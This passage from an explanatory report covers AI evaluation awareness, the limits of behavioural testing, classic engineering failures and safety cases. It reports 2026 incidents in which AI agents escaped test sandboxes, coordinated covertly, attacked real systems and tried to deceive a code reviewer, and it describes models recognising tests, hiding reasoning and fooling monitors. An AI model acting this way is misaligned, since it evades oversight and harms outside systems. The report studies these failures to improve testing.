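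Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, which is enough to separate common problems from rare ones. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared at close to its real rate, even though the WildChat conversations were more than a year older than the model. But for six categories linked to agents' work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat contains mostly short chats, and about two-thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages.

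Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 of the conversations with 15 models from four companies, and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, the automated auditor described earlier, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. This is surprising because Petri invents scenarios designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, while WildChat contains ordinary requests. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether ordinary faults are a good guide to serious ones or Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults too.

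### Forecasts from smaller models

Deployment simulation requires a finished model. Developers also want to know what a model will be able to do before they spend money training it, and one way to predict this is to extrapolate from smaller models.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities were absent in small language models and appeared suddenly in larger ones, so nobody could have predicted them by extending the trend. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the scoring often creates the jump. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, the share of correct answers goes from 0.1% to 11%, 35% and 90%. Scoring only whole answers would therefore show almost nothing and then a leap, even if accuracy on each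 digit improved steadily.

This explains many of the jumps, but predicting them is still difficult. Users need the whole answer to be right, so the developer has to find a smooth measure before the jump and know how it relates to getting the whole answer right. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues also found that on some tasks, even with smooth scoring, models did no better than guessing until their general skill at predicting text passed a threshold.

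Forecasts of a model's general skill at predicting text work well. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast this skill for GPT-4 using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Particular abilities remain harder to forecast, and a new model's behaviour also depends on later training and on the tools it gets. Trends in ability do not directly predict propensities, such as how often a model will lie about its tools.

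### Volkswagen's test detector

All these forecasts assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars that did not. In an official emissions test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. The cars' software recognised the test from clues such as the steering wheel's position, the speed and the air pressure, and then ran the emissions controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency in 2015.

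Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by putting portable equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Repeating the laboratory test would never have exposed the emissions.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the detector deliberately. A language model might learn to detect tests without anyone intending it, because its training data includes a great deal of text about tests and many of its training tasks resemble them. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. This alone doesn't show that the model will behave differently, but a model needs it to do what Volkswagen's software did.

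### How often do models recognise a test?

Williams and colleagues measured this in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed the model a finished conversation and asked whether it came from a test. They also searched the model's reasoning from the conversation for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for metagaming (any reasoning about oversight).

| Source of the conversation | GPT-5.2 calls it a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning contains metagaming |
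|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Artificial tests are easy to spot, often from signs such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Almost all of the 26.8% came from one large test about sabotaging a safety evaluation. In several of the other scheming tests, the reasoning contained no mention of an alignment test.

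Results for other models are less extreme when the test conversations are more varied. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 conversations. Given a random test conversation and a random real one, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each company's family of models, the newest did best.

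Li and colleagues also found that a conversation carries traces of the model that took part in it. Every judge rated conversations with Claude models as more like real use than those with GPT or Gemini models, and a gap remained after the judges had rewritten the last nine messages. Deployment simulation replaces only the last reply, so a new model could, in principle, recognise a replay because the earlier replies aren't in its own style. GPT-5.2 showed no sign of this.

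A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. The UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after each conversation whether it had been a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5%. But Opus 4.5 brought up the subject unprompted 11.0% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 2.3%. A developer who counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often.

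*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a similar gap in six open models. A simple calculation on each model's activations could separate test prompts from real ones fairly well, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no hint of awareness of being tested. The prompts with the most test-like activations were barely more likely than others to produce such a hint. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model talked about being tested so often that the results would be unreliable.

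### Changing what the model believes

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for safety only if it changes the model's behaviour. Researchers can study this by altering the model's belief that it is in a test while keeping the task the same.

One way to test whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is to edit its written reasoning. Donnelly and colleagues describe two experiments that did this, with different results. Bronson Schoen and colleagues added or removed statements about being in a test, and this changed how often models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues did the same with open reasoning models and found small effects at most. The second result is only partly reassuring, because the model's activations may still encode that it is being tested after the sentence saying so is deleted.

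The other way is to change the model's activations. In 2025 Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to add certain notes to its program code only when it recognised a test. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), when they shifted its activations towards those typical of real use, it behaved in the test as it did with users. This is good evidence that the method can work because the researchers knew how the model behaved outside tests, which nobody knows in advance for an ordinary new model. Donnelly and colleagues report that such changes have made other models' behaviour sometimes safer and sometimes less safe.

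*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports internal signs that Claude Mythos Preview was aware of being tested in about 29% of audit scenarios. When Anthropic suppressed these signals, the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it, but its deception and attempts to gain power changed little. It still showed misaligned behaviour less often than two earlier Claude models with no such suppression. So test awareness had made the model look somewhat safer than it was, but didn't account for all of its improvement over those models. The size of the effect is uncertain because altering activations can have side effects, such as the false confessions in AuditBench.

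### Two models that no test can tell apart

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that behaviour in tests can't settle how a model will behave elsewhere. The argument considers two models, one that always follows the rules and one that follows them only when it detects signs of a test. It makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees only the model's behaviour, in a limited set of situations.
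- The model can observe something that differs between tests and real use, and can act on it.
- The two models behave identically in every test situation but differently in some other situation.

Each possible set of test results is then as likely from one model as from the other, so no way of scoring the results can distinguish the models, even if the tests are repeated a million times.

The proof is short because the third assumption contains most of the conclusion. The same reasoning applies to any program with untested inputs, but evaluation awareness adds a reason why better sampling may not help. An ordinary fault affects some share of real requests, so tests that copy the mix of real requests will eventually trigger it. A model that can detect those tests may pass every one, even if it would fail on the same requests from real users.

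Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that have to cross a grid containing lava. One is careful, and the other takes risky shortcuts when it sees few guardrails. Every test layout has visible guardrails, but only half of the real layouts do. Each agent failed in about 0.009% of 100,000 test runs. In the real layouts, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time, and the risk-taking agent failed 48.4% of the time.

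In a second demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to print "refuse" if its instructions said it was in an evaluation and "comply" if they said it was in use. It did so perfectly with the original wording. With reworded instructions, it gave the right answer in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and two-thirds of its responses contained neither label. The model had learned to react to particular phrases, so a tester who varied the wording would soon have noticed something odd. The experiment shows that a model can behave differently in evaluation and in use, but not that ordinary training produces such models or that they would be hard to catch.

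### Realistic tests

The argument itself points to one reply, which is to remove the signs of a test. If a model can't tell tests from use, it can't behave differently in them. Santos-Grueiro gives a bound for cases between these extremes. If tests and real use are equally common, then

V ≤ √(2I),

where V is the largest possible difference between the probabilities of any behaviour in tests and in use, and I is the amount of information that the model's observations give about which one it is in.

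Suppose a model's only clue to whether it is in a test or a real conversation is right 55% of the time in both situations. The clue carries about 0.005 nats of information, so V is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. The model therefore couldn't behave well in every test and badly in half of real conversations.

The bound is much less useful for rare behaviour. Most of the rates that OpenAI tracks are below 1 in 1,000 replies. To guarantee that a rate differs by no more than 1 in 100,000, the clue could be right no more than 50.0005% of the time, and no experiment of a practical size could confirm that. The quantity I also includes everything the model could use, whereas asking GPT-5.2 about a conversation measures only what it reports.

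Comparing forecasts with real use gives a more direct check. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a replay, its real rates of misbehaviour should be consistently higher than the forecasts. The rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was higher than forecast, but other rates were lower, and Williams and colleagues suspect that technical differences in the simulation caused most such errors. The check works only after release and only for behaviour common enough to count, so it would come too late if a model behaved well until it had a chance to do something irreversible.

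### Evidence from inside the model

Santos-Grueiro's other answer is to examine activations as well as behaviour. The theorem no longer applies if the two models produce identical responses through different computations and a tester can detect the difference.

Current tools cannot yet reliably detect when a model recognises a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They could then check whether other methods detected the recognition before the symbol appeared. On one set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5.0% of answers normally and in 94.3% when the instructions said the conversation was an evaluation, so the symbol did respond to the idea of a test. They tried ten simple classifiers, a method that translates activations into likely words, and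 a model trained to answer questions about activations. None could reliably predict the symbol, even though the model mostly relied on obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported a simulation using more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledged that models' awareness of being tested limits what its alignment results show. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported that Astra is unusually aware of tests and can keep incriminating information out of its visible reasoning. If this awareness explains the improvement, Astra should be flagged at a higher rate in employees' real coding sessions than in the simulation. OpenAI can check this by using the same grader on both.

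## Why do systems that passed their checks still surprise?

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can pass its checks and still misbehave in use. Much simpler systems have also passed their checks and then failed, because the checks relied on an assumption that didn't hold in use. Official investigations often reveal that assumption.

### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket took off on 4 June 1996. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) reports that it behaved normally until 36 seconds into the flight sequence, when both of its inertial reference systems, which measure the rocket's movement, failed together. The rocket veered off course and exploded at an altitude of about 3,700 metres. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains how this happened:

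1. In each inertial reference system, a program for aligning the instruments before lift-off was still running.
2. It converted a 64-bit number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The number was too large, which caused an error.
3. The backup system shut down, as its designers had specified for such errors. The active system ran the same software and shut down one 72-millisecond cycle later.
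4. The active system sent out a diagnostic message, which the main computer treated as flight data.
5. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a change of direction that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its line of flight, and the force of the air tore off its boosters, which triggered its self-destruct system.

The software came from Ariane 4. Its engineers had identified seven conversions that might overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to save processor time, because they judged that those values could never get too large. That judgment was correct for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast.

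In Hoare's terms, the conversion had a precondition that the number must fit in 16 bits, and nobody checked whether it held for the new rocket. An analyser like Astrée might not have caught the error, because its users supply the input ranges, and the code would have passed with Ariane 4's ranges.

The specification for the inertial reference system didn't include Ariane 5's trajectory, so nobody tested the system on that trajectory. Simulations of the whole rocket used a stand-in for the system because the project considered the real one already qualified. According to BTW Media, investigators reproduced the failure after the accident by simulating the actual flight, so a suitable test could have found the fault before launch. The alignment program had no use in flight, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for a while after lift-off so that engineers could quickly restart a countdown that had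 stopped in its last few seconds.

### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike's Falcon is security software that runs in the core of Windows. To respond quickly to new attacks, the company sends small files of detection rules, which the program on each computer interprets. According to CrowdStrike's August 2024 analysis, the company had introduced a new type of rule that February. Each rule of this type had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

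The tests didn't catch the missing value because they used a wildcard, meaning "match anything", in field 21, the last field, so Falcon never looked for the value. Four rules of this type also had the wildcard and worked as intended in March and April. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule with a specific condition in that field. A separate program had checked the new rule but assumed that all 21 values would be there. Falcon tried to read the missing value from beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

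CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then the file had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate, and people had to repair many of them by hand. Customers could delay updates to the Falcon program itself, but CrowdStrike sent rule files to everyone at once. If it had sent this file to 1% of those computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed.

### The Flash Crash

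On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to a joint report published that September by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an investment company wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company set its program to target sales of 9% of the previous minute's market volume, with no limit on price or time.

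If the market traded 50,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 4,500 in the next. If volume doubled, so would its sales. This makes sense if high volume means plenty of buyers. But high-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and then began trading them with one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half of all the trading, while their combined holdings rose by only about 200. So volume was high even though few people wanted to buy, and the company's program kept selling.

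The contracts lost more than 5% of their value in four and a half minutes. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading in them for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. The disruption had already spread to individual shares. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60% above or below those of moments before.

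The company's program was not the only cause. The exchange disputed its importance. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing orders he intended to cancel, and US authorities said those orders had contributed to the imbalance. Testing the selling program on past prices wouldn't have revealed the problem, because recorded prices don't react to new orders. A realistic test would have needed to include other firms' programs, which were secret.

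### Security tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, three organisations reported that AI agents had attacked real computer systems during tests of the agents' hacking abilities. Most of the agents were attempting "capture the flag" exercises, in which an agent must break into a target and retrieve hidden data. To measure the most a model can do, testers usually switch off safeguards that would block this work in a released product.

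| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, except indirectly through a service for installing software | Open by mistake | Open deliberately |
| Safeguards not in use | Filters against misuse, and monitoring of the models' reasoning | Filters and monitoring used for released models | Developers' filters against misuse |
| How it came to light | Hugging Face detected an intrusion, and OpenAI later traced it to its own tests | Anthropic reviewed old tests after OpenAI's disclosure | General security monitoring flagged unusual traffic |

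OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI described the test environment as highly isolated. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that engineers had tested the sandbox, the closed environment where the agents worked. But the agents found previously unknown flaws in the service for installing software and used that service to get out.

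OpenAI had also assumed that agents with different tasks would work separately. Instead, they used the same service to leave one another messages and divided up the work. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in this evaluation, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Many agents kept attacking Hugging Face after they already had the right answer, because they had read online that the grading program also checked how they found it. OpenAI's version of that program didn't check this, so the agents gained nothing by continuing.

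In late May, an internal team had noticed the agents' messages and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. Engineers rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the evaluations. By 8 July the agents were communicating again. OpenAI found that its monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion into Hugging Face, but nobody had applied it to these evaluations.

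Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI blamed both the models' misalignment and the missing safeguards. It commissioned an outside review by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May.

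Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, found in six of 141,006 reviewed test runs. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about internet access. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they were given no limits on where to look for the hidden data. In four runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model attacked the real company. In another run, a model published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed. A fourth incident was missed because a search failed to find some of the transcripts. Anthropic reported it in September, after searching about 481 million transcripts and finding nothing else as severe.

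AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the reviewer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had expected the agents to use the internet to download tools. It hadn't told them not to target outsiders, because this seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not review that judgement soon enough. Faulty prompts led some agents to believe the task had no permitted solution, but others misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI concluded that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour, which was more severe than it had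 anticipated.

The rate of harmful runs was 1 in 12 at AISI and about 1 in 23,500 in Anthropic's first review. AISI's figure comes from a single hard challenge with open internet access, while Anthropic's covers a much larger set of tests. At Anthropic's rate, 10,000 randomly chosen runs would have about a 65% chance of including no harmful runs. But four of Anthropic's six harmful runs came from the same exercise, so a tester who repeated that exercise might have found the problem quickly.

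### Were these just configuration errors?

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the evaluation supply chain, since the same partner had built all four exercises. There is a good case for this view, because Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

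But Anthropic withdrew its first explanation in September, because it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. To test those statements, researchers reran the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence in front of them:

- Mythos 5 behaved much the same when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
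- Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when there were signs that nobody had authorised the attack.
- An unreleased research model had stopped by itself in the original run after realising that its target was real, but it continued in most of the reruns.

These results supported Anthropic's August diagnosis of motivated reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic later said that the configuration error was the immediate cause, but that it exposed a second failure, which the company's audits had missed. The audits had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted limits.

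AISI's incident supports the later account, because the internet access there was deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the same runs. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted one run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. These figures depend on the starting point, so they don't show how often a whole run would go wrong. But the difference between the models suggests that the configuration wasn't the whole explanation.

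The same explanation only partly fits the older cases. CrowdStrike's fault was an ordinary mismatch between the 21 inputs its code expected and the 20 it received, but that doesn't explain why the fault reached millions of computers at once. In the Flash Crash, the selling program followed its instructions correctly.

### Perrow and normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresees. They are also tightly coupled, so one event leads quickly to the next and leaves little time to intervene. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

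The Flash Crash fits Perrow's theory best. Trading programs, each following its own rules, together pushed prices down faster than people could respond. The five-second pause loosened the coupling, and prices stopped falling. Perrow also warned that safety devices add complexity and can cause accidents themselves. Two examples of such devices are CrowdStrike's product, which exists to protect computers, and OpenAI's package service, which was provided so that agents could install software without direct internet access.

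The claim that accidents are unavoidable is less convincing in the other cases. Ariane 5 broke up about three seconds after its inertial reference systems failed, but one realistic simulation would have revealed the fault months earlier. CrowdStrike could have loosened the coupling by releasing the file in stages. OpenAI had about seven weeks between the first internal sighting and the 19 July security alert that led it to stop the tests.

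Perrow's theory is also hard to test. An accident seems to confirm it, but a long period without one doesn't refute it, because one may still happen. Dangerous complexity can also be much easier to recognise after an accident than before.

### Leveson and safety constraints

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. She argues that accidents happen when a system fails to enforce the constraints that keep it safe. The system includes managers, regulators and engineers as well as machines. Each acts on a model of what it controls, and a wrong model can cause an accident even if every component works as specified.

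This describes all the cases fairly well. Ariane 5's main computer treated a diagnostic message as flight data, and the selling program treated volume as a sign of demand. In Anthropic's tests, agents needed to be constrained to attack only systems inside the exercise, but the prompts didn't state this constraint, the network didn't enforce it, and nobody was watching for violations in real time. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. OpenAI's early warnings show why Leveson includes the organisation, since the people who handled the July outage lacked information that another team already had.

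Her approach can also cover how developers train a model. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5. The training for one included some tasks that were impossible to complete properly and rewarded the model for accepting that they were. Staff preferred the other version, which scored only slightly worse on alignment tests, within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic chose that version and now considers the decision a mistake. The tests that should have revealed the problem weren't sensitive enough.

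The theory is flexible enough that, after almost any accident, investigators can describe a constraint that would have prevented it. Its fit with past cases is therefore weak evidence for the theory. It is more useful if engineers can use it to identify missing constraints before an accident. Leveson developed a method for this, in which engineers look for ways each control action could be unsafe and for false beliefs that could lead to unsafe actions.

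Reviewers can look for safeguards that depend on the same assumption as the system they protect. Ariane 5's backup ran the same software as the active unit, and CrowdStrike's checking program expected the same 21 values as the rule it checked. Anthropic found a similar weakness when it tested one of its monitors on the run in which Mythos 5 published the harmful package. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning, leaving only the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

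## How is a decision to release justified without certainty?

Reviewers can't look for shared assumptions that nobody has written down. In some industries, companies write them down in a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a particular use of a system would be safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists aerospace, nuclear power and the car industry among the traditional users of safety cases. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators since an inquiry into the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people.

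### A safety case for a shop's chatbot

A safety case divides one top claim into smaller claims that evidence can support, and records the doubts about each. If a furniture shop wanted to replace its chatbot with a language model that answers questions and issues refunds, the top claim would be that the model is safe enough to handle 10,000 conversations a day for three months.

| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption | Recorded doubt |
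|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No customer gets over £200 a day in refunds without a person's approval | A proof about the payment program | Every refund goes through that program | Staff may add other ways to pay |
| 2. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations contain a wrong statement about returns | No errors found in 5,000 replayed conversations | The judge model recognises errors | Staff tried the judge on only 50 known errors |
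| 3. Fewer than 100 replies a month are abusive | A forecast of 10 a month | Customers write much as they did before | Some forecasts of this kind have been far too low |
| 4. Staff can restore the old chatbot within an hour | Two successful drills | Someone notices the problem | Both drills took place on weekdays |

The proof covers everything the model could write. For the second claim, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/5,000, or 0.06%, which is below the limit of 0.1%. The forecast leaves a tenfold margin, which is much larger than the typical error in OpenAI's deployment simulations but smaller than the worst error, a factor of 21.

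If the judge misses half of all errors, the true error rate could be as high as 0.12%, and the test no longer supports claim 2. To support it, the shop would need 6,000 clean conversations instead of 5,000. Claim 1 still holds because it doesn't depend on the judge. If a programmer later lets the model send gift vouchers, the proof remains valid but no longer limits what the model can give away. Opening a branch in another country would weaken claims 2 and 3, because both rely on old conversations.

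The model could also satisfy all four claims and still give a stranger a customer's address. Someone has to argue that the list covers every serious harm, which takes judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes this a separate claim, that its "threat modeling is sufficient".

The report also claims that severe misalignment that is unknown and present in most situations is "very unlikely". Four arguments support this claim, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, how Anthropic trained the current models, and alignment tests. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they can justify the stronger conclusion if they don't all fail for the same reason. One possible shared reason, which Anthropic lists as a limitation, is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That could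 undermine both the current tests and the experience with earlier models.

### How aviation and industry decide

Nobody can test aircraft software for one failure in a billion hours, so the standard DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2011, prescribes a process instead of a failure rate. Engineers first work out the worst effect that a failure of the software could have. This determines the software's level, and the level determines how many objectives they have to meet:

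| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code that tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | No set amount |

One objective is to trace requirements to the code that implements them. At level A, someone other than the author has to check 30 of the 71 objectives.

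The argument for release is indirect because it rests on the expectation that careful work will leave few faults. The good record of airliners supports this, but the level of care depends on someone judging the danger correctly. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had classed unintended activation of the 737 MAX's automatic nose-down system as "major" in normal flight, on the assumption that pilots would quickly counteract it. The system relied on one sensor at a time, and 346 people died in two crashes.

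IEC 61508, the standard for industrial equipment, sets failure rates in four safety integrity levels (SILs). Suppose the pressure in a tank gets dangerously high once every ten years, and the operator will accept an explosion once in 20,000 years. The safety valve may then fail at most one time in 2,000, which requires SIL 3. Engineers can use the failure records of the valve's parts to calculate whether the hardware is good enough. For software, which doesn't wear out, the standard lists techniques to use at each level, and highly recommends formal methods at SIL 4.

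At SIL 4, a device that acts only in an emergency must fail less than once in 10,000 emergencies. By the rule of three, 30,000 tests without a failure could show this. A device that works continuously must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours, and showing that by the same rule would take about 34,000 years of testing without a dangerous failure.

These standards are hard to apply to language models, because nobody can trace a requirement such as honesty to particular weights. A safety case can use any relevant evidence. Anthropic thinks it is probably infeasible to guarantee an AI system's real-world safety mathematically. It wants safety cases to offer a checkable argument, ideally with a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

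### What AI developers do

OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases two months after disclosing that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, describe full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accept that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but not release. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), by November every research job in which a model works as an agent needed an approved safety case.

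*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes how OpenAI's guidelines guard against one-sided arguments. A colleague writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the safety case and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the training. OpenAI must also have a plan for pausing all affected training if a new problem, such as a security vulnerability, invalidates the case.

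OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, divides a model's development into three stages, with a safety review before each move to the next:

1. In the research stage, the model works in closed environments, and OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring.
2. In internal deployment, employees use the model for real work, so its alignment matters more.
3. In external deployment, customers use it too, including some who try to misuse it.

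The second stage already carries serious risks, because the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

In September, OpenAI's monitoring quickly caught a model in training that had got round its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot, but staff were slow to respond. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI explained that the run had not stopped automatically as expected, which left people unsure whether to stop it. Yet a month before the incident, OpenAI had announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*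 (2026) that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. The company has since built Control Room, which cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

Anthropic paused its security evaluations after its own incidents and resumed them with a classifier that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asks outside testers to check that each task has a solution, and to have the model try, under supervision, to break out of the test environment before the real tests begin. Testers must phrase limits as instructions, such as "do not use the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access may be false.

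### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, also calls for outside evaluation, with exceptions for models similar to ones already found safe and for developers who can't find a qualified evaluator. New York and Illinois have their own laws, described by The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and by the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

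| Law | Evaluation | Outside audit | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Developers must evaluate models that pose systemic risks | The code asks for outside evaluators, with exceptions | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| California | Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risk, and summarise the results for new models | None, but they must disclose how far outsiders took part | January 2026 |
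| New York | Large developers must publish a safety framework | None | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Large developers must publish a safety framework | Every year from 2028 | January 2027 |

Unlike aircraft, AI models do not need a regulator's approval before release in the EU or California. Each developer writes its own framework and decides which risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both places, commits the company to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. This is much of what a safety case contains.

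Several developers have also promised outside assessment under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement they signed in September 2026.

### Releasing in stages

Developers can find some of the remaining faults by releasing a model to a few users first, watching what it does, and withdrawing it if necessary. Small stages limit the damage, but they reveal only common faults. If the shop sends 1% of its conversations to the new model for a week, the model handles 700. A fault that affects one conversation in 20,000 has about a 3% chance of appearing in them. At full scale, it would appear about every two days.

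The first users may also differ from later ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced hacking abilities first, followed by more people working in cyber defence. Selected testers can find faults and unnecessary refusals, but their use of the model is a poor guide to what criminals will try.

OpenAI's evidence for releasing Astra included a test with decoy targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This is weaker evidence than it seems because Astra is unusually aware of when it is being tested. It therefore matters that OpenAI also monitors the model in use and can stop a suspicious task.

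Failures in use can improve later tests. When an unreleased OpenAI model took misaligned actions during internal use, OpenAI built a new monitor and replayed some of the same situations. The monitor caught considerably more of the actions, and OpenAI judged those it missed to be of low severity. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi argues that this approach can work if it leads developers to the underlying problem, but becomes dangerous if they only patch each new symptom.

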